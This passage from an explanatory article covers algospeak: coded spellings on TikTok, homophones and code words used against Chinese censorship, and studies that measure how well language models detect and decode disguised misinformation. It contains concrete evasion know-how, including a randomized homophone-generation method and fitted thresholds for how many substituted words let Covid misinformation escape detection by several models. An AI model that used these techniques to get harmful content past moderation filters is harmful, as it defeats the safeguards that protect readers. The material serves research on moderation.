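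The most likely explanation for now is that people learn to disguise some words because real filters catch them, then disguise many others because they can't tell which words the filters catch.

### Gains and costs for ordinary users

The value of coding depends partly on whether the penalty is real. For the creator who teaches about sexual assault, masking a word kept videos visible to the people they were meant to help. Sex educators in the same interviews said that TikTok removed anatomical diagrams but left up openly sexual videos, so they also stood to benefit from coding. Disguising a word that no platform penalises makes a post harder to understand without protecting it.

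Some codes are also useful for reasons unrelated to moderation. In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a researcher describes how "le dollar bean" became a popular way for lesbian TikTok users to refer to themselves. Spellings such as "Isnotreal" for "Israel" show where the writer stands on the war in Gaza. People who use a word to express who they are have little reason to give it up when a filter disappears.

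Coded language mainly harms readers. One sex educator, after losing videos, told viewers to "use these rubber bands on your eggplant", meaning condoms. Most adults will understand, but the viewers who most need the advice may find it hardest to decode. Coding can also make serious speech sound silly. The New Inquiry describes a TikTok comment that accused a cosmetics company of supporting "unaliving watermelon people", meaning the killing of Palestinians. People elsewhere on the internet copied and mocked the comment. A creator of medical videos has complained that odd spellings make her look unprofessional.

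Out of caution, people also replace words they are using innocently. The streaming site Twitch treats "cracker" as a slur, and a community manager for its creators has said that people now say "saltines" when they mean actual crackers.

Coded language evades personal word filters in the same way it evades a platform's blocklist. A reader who has muted "rape" could also mute "grape", the code in Dash's example, but that would hide posts about fruit and wine, and would work only until people changed the code again. The people harmed include some of the survivors the coded posts are meant to help.

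Offers of support also depend on recognising words. TikTok could offer a crisis line to someone searching for "sewer slide" only because it already recognised the phrase. A person in distress who searches for a newer coded phrase may not be shown the crisis line.

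## How Chinese censorship has shaped coded language

TikTok users argue over whether the platform penalises particular words, but Chinese users have less reason to doubt that censorship is real, because officials publish figures on it. Cowhig (2026) translated an article by Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. Zhuang wrote that between 2021 and 2025 the authorities ran more than 60 "Clean and Clear" campaigns, removed 828 million items and took action against 170 million accounts. That is about 450,000 items removed a day. The total covers much more than political speech. China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese posts, lists earlier campaigns against cyberbullying, displays of wealth and gloomy posts at the Lunar New Year.

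Chinese users still have to guess which words are blocked, though.

### Why written Chinese suits disguise

A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable, and there are far more characters than syllables. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert counted 12,166 characters in a large sample of posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter (*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, 2015). If tone, the pitch pattern of a syllable, is ignored, those characters have only 419 different sounds, or about 29 characters for each sound. Mandarin speakers use tone to distinguish many of these characters, but readers can often tell from context that a tone is wrong and what it should be. A writer who wants to replace a character with a similar-sounding one can therefore choose among dozens.

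Chinese homophones can consist of ordinary characters or even form ordinary words, whereas English sound-alikes such as "seggs" usually look odd. When a homophone is an ordinary word, a platform that blocks it will also block people using it innocently.

Writers can also use pinyin, either spelling out a syllable or writing only the initials of a word. "Zf" can stand for *zhengfu*, "government", but also for *zufang*, "to rent a home", so readers have to work out which one is meant from the rest of the sentence.

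Writers can also use the shapes of characters, many of which are made of smaller parts. The surname Hu, 胡, splits into 古 and 月, which a reader can put back together by eye. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes an article from the news site Rest of World about a joke made entirely from shapes. Writers follow 又, which means "again", with 双, 叒 and 叕, which contain it two, three and four times, so 又 appears ten times in four characters.

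Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so software has to decide where each word begins and ends. According to *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012), newly invented words and lookalike characters make that harder.

Chinese writers used puns long before the internet, and people later used them to get around online censorship too. In the same Rest of World article, Shaohua Guo, who has written a book on the Chinese internet, calls such wordplay an old literary tradition that social media made more popular.

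### Grass mud horses, river crabs and 4 June

Four well-known codes show how close the sounds need to be:

| Code | Literal meaning | What it stands for | Difference in sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 草泥马 *cǎo ní mǎ* | grass mud horse | 肏你妈 *cào nǐ mā*, "fuck your mother" | All three tones |
| 河蟹 *héxiè* | river crab | 和谐 *héxié*, "harmonise", slang for "censor" | Tone of the second syllable |
| 荷兰 *Hélán* | Holland | 河南 *Hénán*, a Chinese province | One consonant |
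| 米兔 *mǐ tù* | rice rabbit | The English phrase "me too" | Mandarin approximation of English |

The grass mud horse became a mythical animal that looked like an alpaca. What's on Weibo's *Weibo Vows to Crack Down on Homophones and ‘Misspelled’ Words* describes it as a raised middle finger to the internet authorities. Everyone got the joke, presumably including the censors, so the term hid very little and was useful mainly as mockery.

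Chinese internet users have changed their slang for censorship more than once. In 2004 the Communist Party announced the goal of a "harmonious society", and the government gave harmony as a reason for censoring the internet. Users began to say that a deleted post "had been harmonised". When censors blocked "harmonious" too, users wrote "river crab", which sounds similar in Mandarin. Some wrote "aquatic product" instead, which sounds nothing like "harmonious" and makes sense only to readers who already know "river crab".

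Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite a March 2008 blog post about the river crab by the internet researcher Ethan Zuckerman. In July 2022, La Prensa Latina's *Chinese social networks crack down on tricks used to circumvent censorship* still used the term as the standard example of a coded word. A code can evidently stay in use long after censors learn it. This one has probably lasted partly because people also eat river crabs, so a platform that blocked the word would also block many ordinary posts about food.

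Censors have been less tolerant of references to 4 June 1989, when the army killed protesters in Beijing. Chinese speakers call the date *liu si*, "six four" (六四). Users have written it with the formal versions of the numerals (陆肆), or spelled one number in Latin letters ("liu四"). By 2014, according to What's on Weibo, both were among 64 blocked terms connected with Tiananmen. Radio Free Asia's *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words* explains another code, "May 35", which means 4 June because that is four days after the end of May. Because the code depends on arithmetic, a filter for sound-alikes won't catch it.

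The "rice rabbit" hashtag dates from 2018, when Chinese social media blocked #MeToo. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 377*, users created it, beginning with the character for rice, to keep discussing sexual harassment.

Sometimes a single substitution leads to a whole vocabulary. In July 2022, protests by Henan bank customers who couldn't withdraw their savings turned violent, and posts about Henan began to disappear. Users wrote about Holland instead. The Taipei Times (2022) quotes the slogan "Save the depositors of Dutch banks". Soon Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, became "Amsterdam" and bank deposits became "tulips". Neither word sounds like the one it replaced, so a censor with a complete list of homophones for Zhengzhou would still have missed "Amsterdam". Once readers knew that Holland meant Henan, writers could use anything they associated with Holland as code.

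### What Weibo users do, and when they keep quiet

*How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of Weibo users about censorship. A Chinese survey site took the questionnaire down after two days because it contained politically sensitive questions. The researchers moved it to Qualtrics, a foreign survey service, and Weibo then suspended two researchers who had shared the link. They received 1,346 responses, of which 526 were usable. About 80 per cent of the respondents were women, 70 per cent were between 18 and 24, and 68 per cent were students.

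Seventy-nine per cent of survey respondents said Weibo had censored them, most often over current events and Covid. People who had been censored had more reason to answer, so the share among all Weibo users may be much lower.

The five researchers listed 14 strategies from their own years on Weibo. Three use sound: writing a word in pinyin, writing only its pinyin initials, and replacing it with a homophone. Users also translate words into English, use emoji, or invent code names, such as "Big White" for pandemic workers in white coveralls. To break up the text that software looks for, they insert symbols between characters, reverse or shuffle the characters, or write in "Martian language", a mixture of rare characters, pieces of characters and other symbols. They also turn text into images, which they may then scribble on or rotate. Other strategies are to write satire, or to publish something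 harmless and put the real message in a comment or in the post's edit history.

Respondents thought satire, initials and homophones worked best. These are opinions, since the survey didn't track any posts, but other studies provide some support for satire and homophones. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021) cites a 2016 study by Lee, who found that satire delays censorship and often escapes it. A satirical post may contain no altered words, in which case a better filter for misspellings wouldn't catch it. The support for homophones comes from the experiment by Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues.

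The survey provides less evidence of how often people choose silence over code. About 90 per cent of respondents said they censored themselves, but the researchers defined self-censorship as deciding "whether or not to say something, what to say, and how to say", which covers both a user who writes "Holland" and one who writes nothing. Still, 84 per cent agreed that self-censorship made them less willing to express themselves. Another reported motive was fear of the police, with 48 per cent censoring themselves to avoid a summons, whereas an American who writes "unalive" on TikTok is usually worried about losing viewers.

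Other evidence is mixed. Zhao's film narrators disguised words about killing but hardly any political terms. King, Pan and Roberts, cited by Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues, found that Chinese censors mainly remove posts that promote collective action, such as protests, whether the posts support or oppose the government. Zhang and Pan (2019), also summarised in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic*, built a system to find posts about collective action and concluded that censorship didn't greatly reduce the number it found. So people keep posting about the subject that censors target most.

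Both results make sense if silence depends on what a person stands to lose. A narrator with a large Douyin channel loses little by avoiding politics altogether. Someone whose savings are stuck in a Henan bank has a strong reason to post, and strangers who join in with a tulip joke risk less than the organisers.

### What homophones cost the censors

Early studies of Weibo found that censors worked quickly. *Systemization of Pluggable Transports for Censorship Resistance* (2014) reports that about 30 per cent of removals happened within half an hour of posting and about 90 per cent within a day. Software checked posts for keywords, and many human censors read posts too.

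Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues wanted to make that work more expensive. The weakness of a popular code is that a censor can add it to the blocklist, so they wrote a program that produces a different homophone each time. For each character in a censored word, the program finds all the characters with the same sound, ignoring tone. It combines them into possible replacements and gives each replacement a score:

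score = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n)

Here p(1) measures how common the first replacement character is on Weibo compared with other characters that share its sound, p(2) does the same for the second, and so on. A high score means that the replacement consists of common characters, which readers will know and which also appear in many innocent posts. The program keeps the 20 highest-scoring replacements and picks one at random. It shortens words of four or more characters, because long strings are rare and a platform could block their homophones without affecting many other users.

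Researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and posted each one twice from new accounts, once in its original wording and once with homophones. They then monitored the posts for 48 hours.

| Outcome | Original wording | With homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to other users at some point | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
| Gone after 48 hours for any reason | 226 | 239 |
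| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Average time before removal, for posts removed while the account stayed active | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

Homophones helped slightly more posts get through the initial check, but made no significant difference to how many were still up after two days. The researchers emphasise that the disguised posts lasted three times as long on average before removal. That figure compares 177 disguised posts with only 31 of the 226 original posts that disappeared, the ones removed from accounts that stayed active. The other 195 probably disappeared when Weibo blocked or froze the accounts, as it did with six of the 12. A few extra hours can still matter during a protest, when people are forwarding messages to one another.

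More than half of the plainly worded posts also survived, although Weibo had censored all of them before. The researchers suggest that this was because their new accounts had no followers, which gave censors less reason to act, and because many of the posts discussed old news. Posts about more recent events were more likely to disappear. Whether a post survives can therefore depend on the account as well as the words, which makes it even harder for users to work out which words are blocked.

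Native speakers had little trouble understanding the disguised posts, so the researchers estimated how many innocent posts Weibo would hide if it blocked the homophones. The homophones of each censored word appeared in an average of 5,510 posts in a sample of 11.7 million uncensored ones. At Weibo's volume of roughly 100 million posts a day, blocking one word's homophones would hide about 47,000 innocent posts daily. Blocking the homophones of all 422 censored words in the study would hide almost 20 million, or a fifth of the day's total.

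The alternative was to have people read the matches. A fast censor could read about 50 posts a minute, so each word would add more than 15 hours of work a day. All 422 words would take about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. This estimate assumes that a person reads every match. Today, a classifier could use the rest of the post to dismiss many of them, so the job would probably take much less labor.

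Weibo also had commercial reasons to tolerate some evasion. *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013) argues that the company tried to do just enough to satisfy the government without driving users away, and that two friends using a new euphemism between themselves were a low priority. The study found no sign of an arms race between evasion and censorship at that time. A code is therefore safest while few people use it, but protesters who want to reach the public need one that many people know.

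### Campaigns against irregular characters

On 13 July 2022, the week that users wrote "Holland" for Henan, Weibo announced a campaign against users who spread harmful information with homophones, variant characters and other "misspelled words". According to a translation by What's on Weibo, the company promised more inspections, better keyword detection and incentives for users to write standard characters, and asked users to report violations. The topic drew more than 180 million views. Some users wrote that they had better say nothing at all, while others joked that they would keep misspelling words because they were too poorly educated to know the right characters.

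The video site Bilibili took similar action at the same time. *Bilibili, Weibo rectify wrongly written words to standardize usage, spread traditional culture* (2022), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, presented both campaigns as a service to the Chinese language. Weibo's announcement was more direct about the aim of stopping harmful information.

The central government took up the issue on 11 October 2024. *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, reported that the internet regulator and the Ministry of Education would act against language with distorted sound, form or meaning, along with vulgar slang and "ambiguous expressions". They would focus on prominent places such as home pages and trending lists. The stated aim was to protect children. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’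 use of language* reported that experts saw the campaign as an attempt to curb young users' slang and abbreviations.

Many Weibo users blamed the censors for the language the campaign was meant to clean up. "There are too many 'sensitive words,' so we use homophones instead," one wrote, in China Digital Times' translation. Another asked why the platforms didn't publish their lists of blocked words first. A third pointed out that video makers weren't filling their subtitles with abbreviations just to be inventive. Three days after the announcement, Weibo was filtering the comments, and many had disappeared.

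These comments are good evidence of how users explain their own behaviour, but not that users would return to the plain words if the lists were dropped. The 2022 campaign evidently didn't end the practice, because two years later the regulator announced action against the same kinds of spelling.

More recently, the authorities in Beijing told platforms to upgrade their review systems to better detect new variants of banned material, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The order was part of a national campaign against faked voices and faces, false information and other misuse of AI. It wasn't specifically about homophones, but it covers variants that nobody has listed yet.

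### The same methods in sales talk and harmful videos

Chinese livestream hosts use similar codes to sell things. In July 2022, the author Li Shanglong complained on Weibo that Douyin had sent him eight violation notices in one day, each of which interrupted his livestream. China Media Project's *dont you dare say wechat* (2022) discusses the words he blamed. He replaced *miaosha*, "limited-time offer", with *miao miao*, which leaves out a character meaning "kill". He said "facemasks" for the pandemic, and called his livestream studio a "bo-bo room", after the sound of bubbles. Li also avoided naming WeChat, because it belongs to Tencent, a rival of Douyin's owner ByteDance.

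Douyin replied that hosts could say "WeChat" and "limited-time offer", and that it had never required substitutes. But it confirmed that it set conditions for limited-time offers and warned hosts who sent buyers to WeChat to pay. It said it also required "standardised expressions" about the pandemic, to stop sellers from exploiting people's sympathy. Li may have been wrong about which words Douyin had banned, but he was right that some topics could get him into trouble. A host can't easily tell whether the platform is protecting its business, applying consumer rules or carrying out state censorship, and may use the same substitute in all three cases.

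These habits spread beyond livestreams, much as "unalive" spread to school essays in English. One language teacher wrote in response to Li that such words were appearing in her students' papers, and that the students often couldn't see what was wrong with the words.

People also use codes to hide material that most parents would want removed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, studied videos that could harm teenagers on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. They set up accounts that imitated teenage users and collected the videos the apps recommended. The harmful ones included sexualised footage of minors, self-injury, dangerous stunts and attempts to recruit children for money.

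The researchers checked 1,755 harmful videos by hand and found coded terms in the titles, captions, on-screen text or speech of at least 11.05 per cent. Most of the terms were everyday phrases with a second meaning, closer to the "tulips" method than to homophones. More of the videos, 23.36 per cent, used what the researchers call noise injection, in which creators add reassuring slogans, piles of emoji or visual effects to keep moderation software from detecting the harmful content.

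The 11 per cent figure applies to this collection and may not hold for harmful videos in general. The researchers found many of the videos using keywords that recurred in earlier ones, which could have raised the share containing known codes. They also counted only 13 types of coded expression, so they will have missed any they didn't recognise.

Zhou and colleagues found that disguised videos were more likely than plainly described ones to survive their first month. But about 83 per cent of all the harmful videos they found on Douyin in December 2025, and about 96 per cent of those on Kwai, were still up a month later. At most about a third of the hand-checked videos were disguised, so most of the survivors probably weren't. Slow enforcement seems to have kept more of these videos online than clever wording did.

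A national crackdown in September 2025 appears to have made a much larger difference. The researchers followed two of their imitation accounts through it. In July, 14.64 per cent of the videos recommended to one account and 12.92 per cent of those recommended to the other were harmful. In October the shares were 2.90 and 3.14 per cent, and they rose only slightly by December. This suggests platforms can keep much of this material out of teenagers' feeds when the state presses them to, even if creators go on disguising it. But two accounts are a small sample, and part of the drop may have been seasonal, since July falls in the school holidays and October and December don't.

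## How far a message can be disguised and still be understood

Weibo users who didn't know the joke about Holland and Henan would have thought a post about tulips in Amsterdam was about flowers. Each further change makes platforms less likely to detect a message and readers less likely to understand it.

Fillies and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade-off and tested it on seven language models. The general idea is more reliable than the exact numbers.

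### Readers and bystanders

The model starts from the work of the psychologist Herbert Clark, whose *Using language* (1996) describes conversation as a joint action, like a piano duet, in which each person's part works only if it fits the other's. A speaker picks words that a particular listener can understand, and the listener works out the meaning from what they both know, which Clark calls their common ground.

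Clark also distinguishes the people a speaker addresses from those who overhear. A bystander is openly present but takes no part in the conversation, while an eavesdropper listens without the speaker's knowledge. Speakers owe overhearers nothing and may try to shut them out. In Clark's example, Alan is looking for his dog and asks Barbara whether she has seen "you-know-what" come by, so that a man standing nearby won't know what he means.

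In the account by Fillies and colleagues, a writer's audience is in Barbara's position and the moderation software is the bystander. They define algospeak as a register, a style of language suited to a situation, in which people deliberately change the form of what they express, whether in spelling, sound, wording, grammar or images. The writer aims to be understood by people but not by fully automated moderation. Because the definition depends on this aim, it also covers attempts that fail.

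If Barbara doesn't understand Alan, she can say so at once, and he can try again. Clark counts this immediate exchange among the features of face-to-face talk that writing lacks. Someone who posts a video has less chance to clear up a misunderstanding, because a puzzled viewer might ask in the comments but can more easily scroll on.

### The point at which most readers lose the meaning

Fillies and colleagues assume that the writer wants as many people as possible to understand. Let U(m) be the share of a community that recovers the meaning of a message disguised to level m, and let D(m) be the probability that a detector flags it. Both fall as m rises. The researchers describe the fall in understanding with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

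U(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(a(m − b)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and *a* sets how steeply understanding falls. When m equals b, the exponent is zero and U is one half. So b is the amount of disguise beyond which most of a community no longer understands the message. The researchers call disguise "modulation" and this point the Majority Understandable Modulation. They consider a message beyond it a code for insiders rather than algospeak.

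The writer's best choice is the level that maximises

U(m) × (1 − D(m))

which is the chance that a reader understands multiplied by the chance that the detector misses the message. Fillies and colleagues expect the best level to lie just below the point where most readers drop out.

### Seven hundred disguised sentences

To test the model, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each containing Covid-19 misinformation, such as a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen. They checked that OpenAI's GPT-4o classed all 20 as misinformation, then had it pick the six words in each sentence that mattered most to that classification. A researcher replaced these words by hand, starting with the most important. The five levels of disguise ranged from about 10 to about 50 per cent of the sentence, with roughly one more word replaced at each level.

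The researchers repeated this for seven kinds of disguise, for a total of 700 sentences. They took the seven kinds from *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024). That paper sorted terms that *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023) had collected through interviews with TikTok creators. Two of the kinds respell a word, one as a nonsense string and the other as a different real word, such as "grape" for "rape". The rest are abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases, sound-alikes such as "Kovit", and code words, which are ordinary words given a new meaning.

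The researchers then ran two tests on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-VL 32B. In the detection test, they asked each model whether a sentence contained misinformation and took the majority answer from three runs. In the recovery test, they asked each model to reconstruct the altered words and counted a success only if the result was at least 95 per cent similar to the original.

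### The curve for code words

The researchers give the fullest results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They fitted this curve to the share of sentences that escaped detection:

evasion = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(m − x0)))

Here m is the number of replaced words, x0 is the number at which half the sentences escape detection, and k is the steepness of the curve. For code words, k is 1.48 and x0 is 2.71. With one word replaced, k(m − x0) is 1.48 × (1 − 2.71), or −2.53. The exponential of 2.53 is about 12.6, so the evasion rate is 1/(1 + 12.6), or about 7 per cent. With three words replaced, the same calculation gives 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 61 per cent.

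The recovery curve has the same form but slopes the other way, and it falls below one half at 0.85 words. In other words, GPT-4o-mini usually failed to recover even a single code word. For words respelled as other real words, the order is reversed: half the sentences escape at 4.18 replaced words, while recovery stays above half until 4.59. The fitted curves give these percentages:

| Words replaced | Code words: escape detection | Code words: recovered | Respelled as real words: escape detection | Respelled as real words: recovered |
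|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 30 | 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 26 | under 1 | 5 | 71 |
| 3 | 61 | under 1 | 17 | 63 |
| 4 | 87 | under 1 | 44 | 55 |
| 5 | 97 | under 1 | 75 | 47 |

The formula for the best level multiplies the chance that a sentence escapes the detector by the chance that the reader understands it. By this measure, code words do very badly. One code word gives a combined chance of about 2 per cent, and a second makes escape more likely but leaves the reader unable to understand the sentence. Five respelled words give about 35 per cent, the best result in the table. That level is slightly past the point where most readers stop understanding, whereas Fillies and colleagues expect the best level to be just below it. A writer can reasonably accept losing half the audience if a plainer message would have reached almost nobody.

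The thresholds for all seven methods, again for GPT-4o-mini, differ far more in recovery than in detection:

| Disguise | Words replaced when half the sentences escape | Words replaced when recovery falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Respelled as nonsense | Not reached | Not reached |
| Respelled as another real word | 4.18 | 4.59 |
| Abbreviation | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| Emoji | 3.78 | 1.46 |
| Paraphrase | 4.43 | 0.76 |
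| Code word | 2.71 | 0.85 |
| Sound-alike | 5.20 (beyond the tested range) | Not reached |

All seven models stopped recovering the code words before they stopped detecting the misinformation. With respelled real words, this order reversed only in GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude and Grok. Llama, Ministral and Qwen failed to recover most of these words after a single replacement.

### Which disguises should become popular

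These results suggest that a writer addressing strangers should keep the look or sound of the original word, as "seggs" and "le$bean" do. The Deutsche Welle team that uses symbols and asterisks but avoids substitute words seems to have reached the same conclusion from experience.

Some code words are popular anyway, such as "accountant" for "sex worker". The experiment used only new, unexplained code words, so it doesn't show that popular ones are hard to read. Established terms are much easier. Fillies and Paschke found that GPT-4 could decode 79.4 per cent of known algospeak terms shown alone and 98.5 per cent with an example sentence. Introducing a code word takes a lot of effort, but using it again takes very little once an audience has learned it.

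The weakness of light respelling is that language models can usually still detect the message. According to the fitted curve, a sentence with one word respelled as another real word escapes detection by GPT-4o-mini only about 1 per cent of the time. Nonsense spellings do little better. The model still flagged more than 80 per cent of sentences that contained five of them. Fillies and colleagues point out that swaps such as "3" for "e" are so well established that they hardly affect a language model. The most readable disguises therefore work mainly against word lists. If platforms come to rely on models that process whole sentences, people who write "seggs" will be less protected, and may have to choose between plain words and codes that some of their audience can't follow.

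In the figures reported by Fillies and colleagues, all seven models could recover abbreviations at heavier levels of disguise than paraphrases. Abbreviations were easier to detect than paraphrases for only two of the models. They got past four others after fewer replacements than paraphrases did, and the seventh showed no difference. These results don't support the researchers' suggestion that moderators would benefit if abusive users moved from paraphrases to more rigid forms such as abbreviations, which the researchers expect to be easier to detect and harder to understand.

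### Recovering words and understanding sentences

The biggest doubt about the experiment is whether its two tests are comparable. A model can flag a sentence from its gist, which the unaltered words often supply, but to pass the recovery test it must reproduce the missing words almost exactly. A reader who takes a code word to mean "jab" when the writer meant "vaccine" has understood the message, but could fail such a test. This stricter marking may partly explain the finding that disguised messages become unintelligible before they escape detection.

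Readers may report no trouble understanding a disguised message even when they can't work out all the original words. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues gave their 608 homophone-altered Weibo posts to 22 people recruited online as native Chinese speakers, with three people reading each post. The readers tried to find the replaced words and guess the originals, and said whether they had trouble understanding the post. They recovered every original word in only about 30 per cent of the 1,824 readings and at least half the words in about 60 per cent, but they reported trouble understanding the post in fewer than 3 per cent.

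The researchers helped these readers by telling them that the posts contained homophones. People can also believe they have understood a post when they haven't. On the other hand, the readers were seeing old posts by strangers, and the writers' own followers would probably have done better. Word recovery seems to be a poor proxy for understanding, at least for homophones, and the threshold of 0.85 code words is probably too low for human readers.

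Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that they need experiments with people. For *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), researchers showed online workers two altered versions of the same word, drawn from 7,600 common English words, without showing the original. They asked which version was more legible, or whether both or neither were legible. Researchers could easily use the same method to rank respellings, but a test of code words would need whole sentences and a question about what the writer meant.

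### How firm the numbers are

Each curve is fitted to six points, one for the unaltered text and one for each of the five levels of disguise. Each point summarises only 20 sentences, so a single sentence can move it by five percentage points. All the sentences are in English and about one topic, and a researcher invented the disguises instead of taking them from real posts.

Some curves also fit badly. GPT-4o-mini's curve for recovering words respelled as other real words implies that the model would fail on about 17 per cent of unaltered sentences. The difference between 4.59 and 4.18 depends on that curve, so it is weak evidence that detection fails first. Several other recovery thresholds are exactly 6.0, which is outside the tested range and looks like a limit set by the fitting program. Three are negative, which is impossible for a number of replaced words.

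The comparison between models also contains oddities. Ministral and Qwen have identical recovery thresholds, to four decimal places, for five of the seven methods, which is surprising for two different models. The paper also gives GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold for code words as 2.71 in one place and 3.70 in another. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the researchers report that 80 per cent of sentences escaped detection at the fourth level, and the curve predicts 87 per cent with a threshold of 2.71 but only 61 per cent with 3.70.

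The evidence for the direction of the results is stronger. The researchers also used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity falls as another rises, without assuming an S-shaped curve. As the disguise got heavier, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and recovery fell significantly in 33.

The models are now old, and four of the seven date from 2024. Newer ones may well decode more, but the experiment gives little reason to think they will also be harder to fool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, both from late 2025, recovered code words slightly better than the much smaller Llama did. Yet it took only about 1.7 code words for half the sentences to get past them, compared with 2.7 for Llama. Perhaps a stronger model takes the altered sentence more literally and finds no false claim about Covid in it, though the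 researchers didn't test this.

### Why close communities can disguise more

In the formula for understanding, a community with more shared knowledge has a larger b, which shifts the whole curve so that its members can follow more heavily disguised messages. If a group knew its codes well enough to raise b from 0.85 to 3, with everything else unchanged, half the group would understand a sentence with three code words, and 61 per cent of such sentences would still escape GPT-4o-mini. The chance that a sentence would both escape the model and be understood would rise from almost nothing to about 30 per cent.

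Clark explains in the chapter *Common ground* why it isn't enough for each member to know the code privately. A fact is common ground when the members have a shared basis for it, such as a video that the whole community has watched. That basis has to make the fact clear to each member and show them that the others have the same basis. Someone who knows that "accountant" means "sex worker", but doesn't know whether anyone else does, can't count on being understood.

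Clark adds that words have their conventional meanings within particular communities. Botanists, for example, use "fruit" for things that most people wouldn't call fruit. Outsiders may know that a group has special terms without knowing what they are. In the Instagram communities that *Thyghgapp* describes, the spellings of restricted tags grew more complex over time. Regular users could learn each new spelling from the last, but a newcomer who saw only the latest one would have had a harder time understanding it.

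Writers still have to judge how much their readers know. Clark describes research by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which Columbia University students estimated how many fellow students could identify various public figures. The estimates were very accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.95 with the true numbers. But students who recognised General Alexander Haig gave much higher estimates for him than students who didn't. A writer who already knows a code is likely to overestimate how many readers know it too.

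Friendship can make people overestimate even more how well they understand each other. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) had people follow spoken directions from a friend or a stranger. Those listening to a friend were more likely to reach for an object that only they could see, forgetting that the friend couldn't have meant it. Members of a close community may likewise overestimate how well they understand one another, even though they can follow codes that a stranger wouldn't understand.

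## How well language models read coded language

In the experiment by Fillies and colleagues, models sometimes flagged a sentence without being able to recover its missing words. A model may also interpret a code correctly and still treat it as harmless. To read coded language well, a model has to recognize that the words aren't meant literally, work out what they mean, and act on that meaning when moderating a post or answering a question. Recent tests suggest that models are best at explaining codes presented in context and worst at acting on that meaning.

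### Noticing the code

Some Chinese-speaking diners write bad reviews on Google Maps in a way that restaurant owners abroad won't understand. One example is "Newspaper eat". In Mandarin, "not tasty" is *bù hǎo chī* (不好吃). Said quickly, the first two syllables run together and the phrase sounds like *bào chī* (报吃), which literally means "newspaper eat". The writer then translates that into English. To understand the review, a reader has to translate it back into Mandarin, say it aloud, and recognize the original phrase. Software that processes only the literal English misses the complaint about the food.

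*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* presents a dataset of such reviews called CodedLang. The researchers first read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of US restaurants and found coded language in only 19, or 0.35 per cent, which was too few for a useful test. They then made a dictionary of known codes and searched a much larger collection for reviews containing them. They also retrieved reviews whose English machine translation still had pinyin in it, a sign that the translator had failed. They checked the results by hand, added new codes to the dictionary, and repeated the search until it found nothing new. The finished dataset has 7,744 reviews, of which 900 are coded.

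The researchers then asked five models whether each review contained coded language:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

These scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability. The prompt defined coded language and gave examples of each type, and some of those examples also appear in the reviews, such as "fried chicken" (*chǎo jī*) for "super" (*chāojí*). The dictionary search also favoured codes that somebody had already recorded. The researchers acknowledge that they will have missed the most original codes, which are probably the hardest for models too.

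Many of the codes don't hide anything important. The most common one, which appears 102 times, replaces the everyday particle *de* with *di* ("drip") to sound cute. A platform has no reason to act on this substitution, so a model could score well here by spotting playful spelling while missing disguised complaints.

The researchers also asked the models to name the type of code in each review. These are the F1 scores of the three strongest models:

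| Type of code | Reviews | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone that is itself a real phrase | 333 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Homophone that makes no sense as written | 292 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Pinyin or other letters for sounds | 200 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Emoji | 48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Whole sentence scrambled | 47 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Lookalike characters | 34 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
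| Sounds borrowed across languages | 7 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

DeepSeek was the best at detecting codes but usually worse than Gemini and GPT-5-mini at identifying their type. All three did well on scrambled sentences, which any reader can see are wrong. Gemini and DeepSeek were also better at identifying homophones that make no sense as written than those that form a real phrase. The latter group, which includes "newspaper eat", has only seven reviews, too few to rank the models. GPT-5-mini found all seven, but only about one in 20 of the reviews it put in that group belonged there.

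### False alarms when codes are rare

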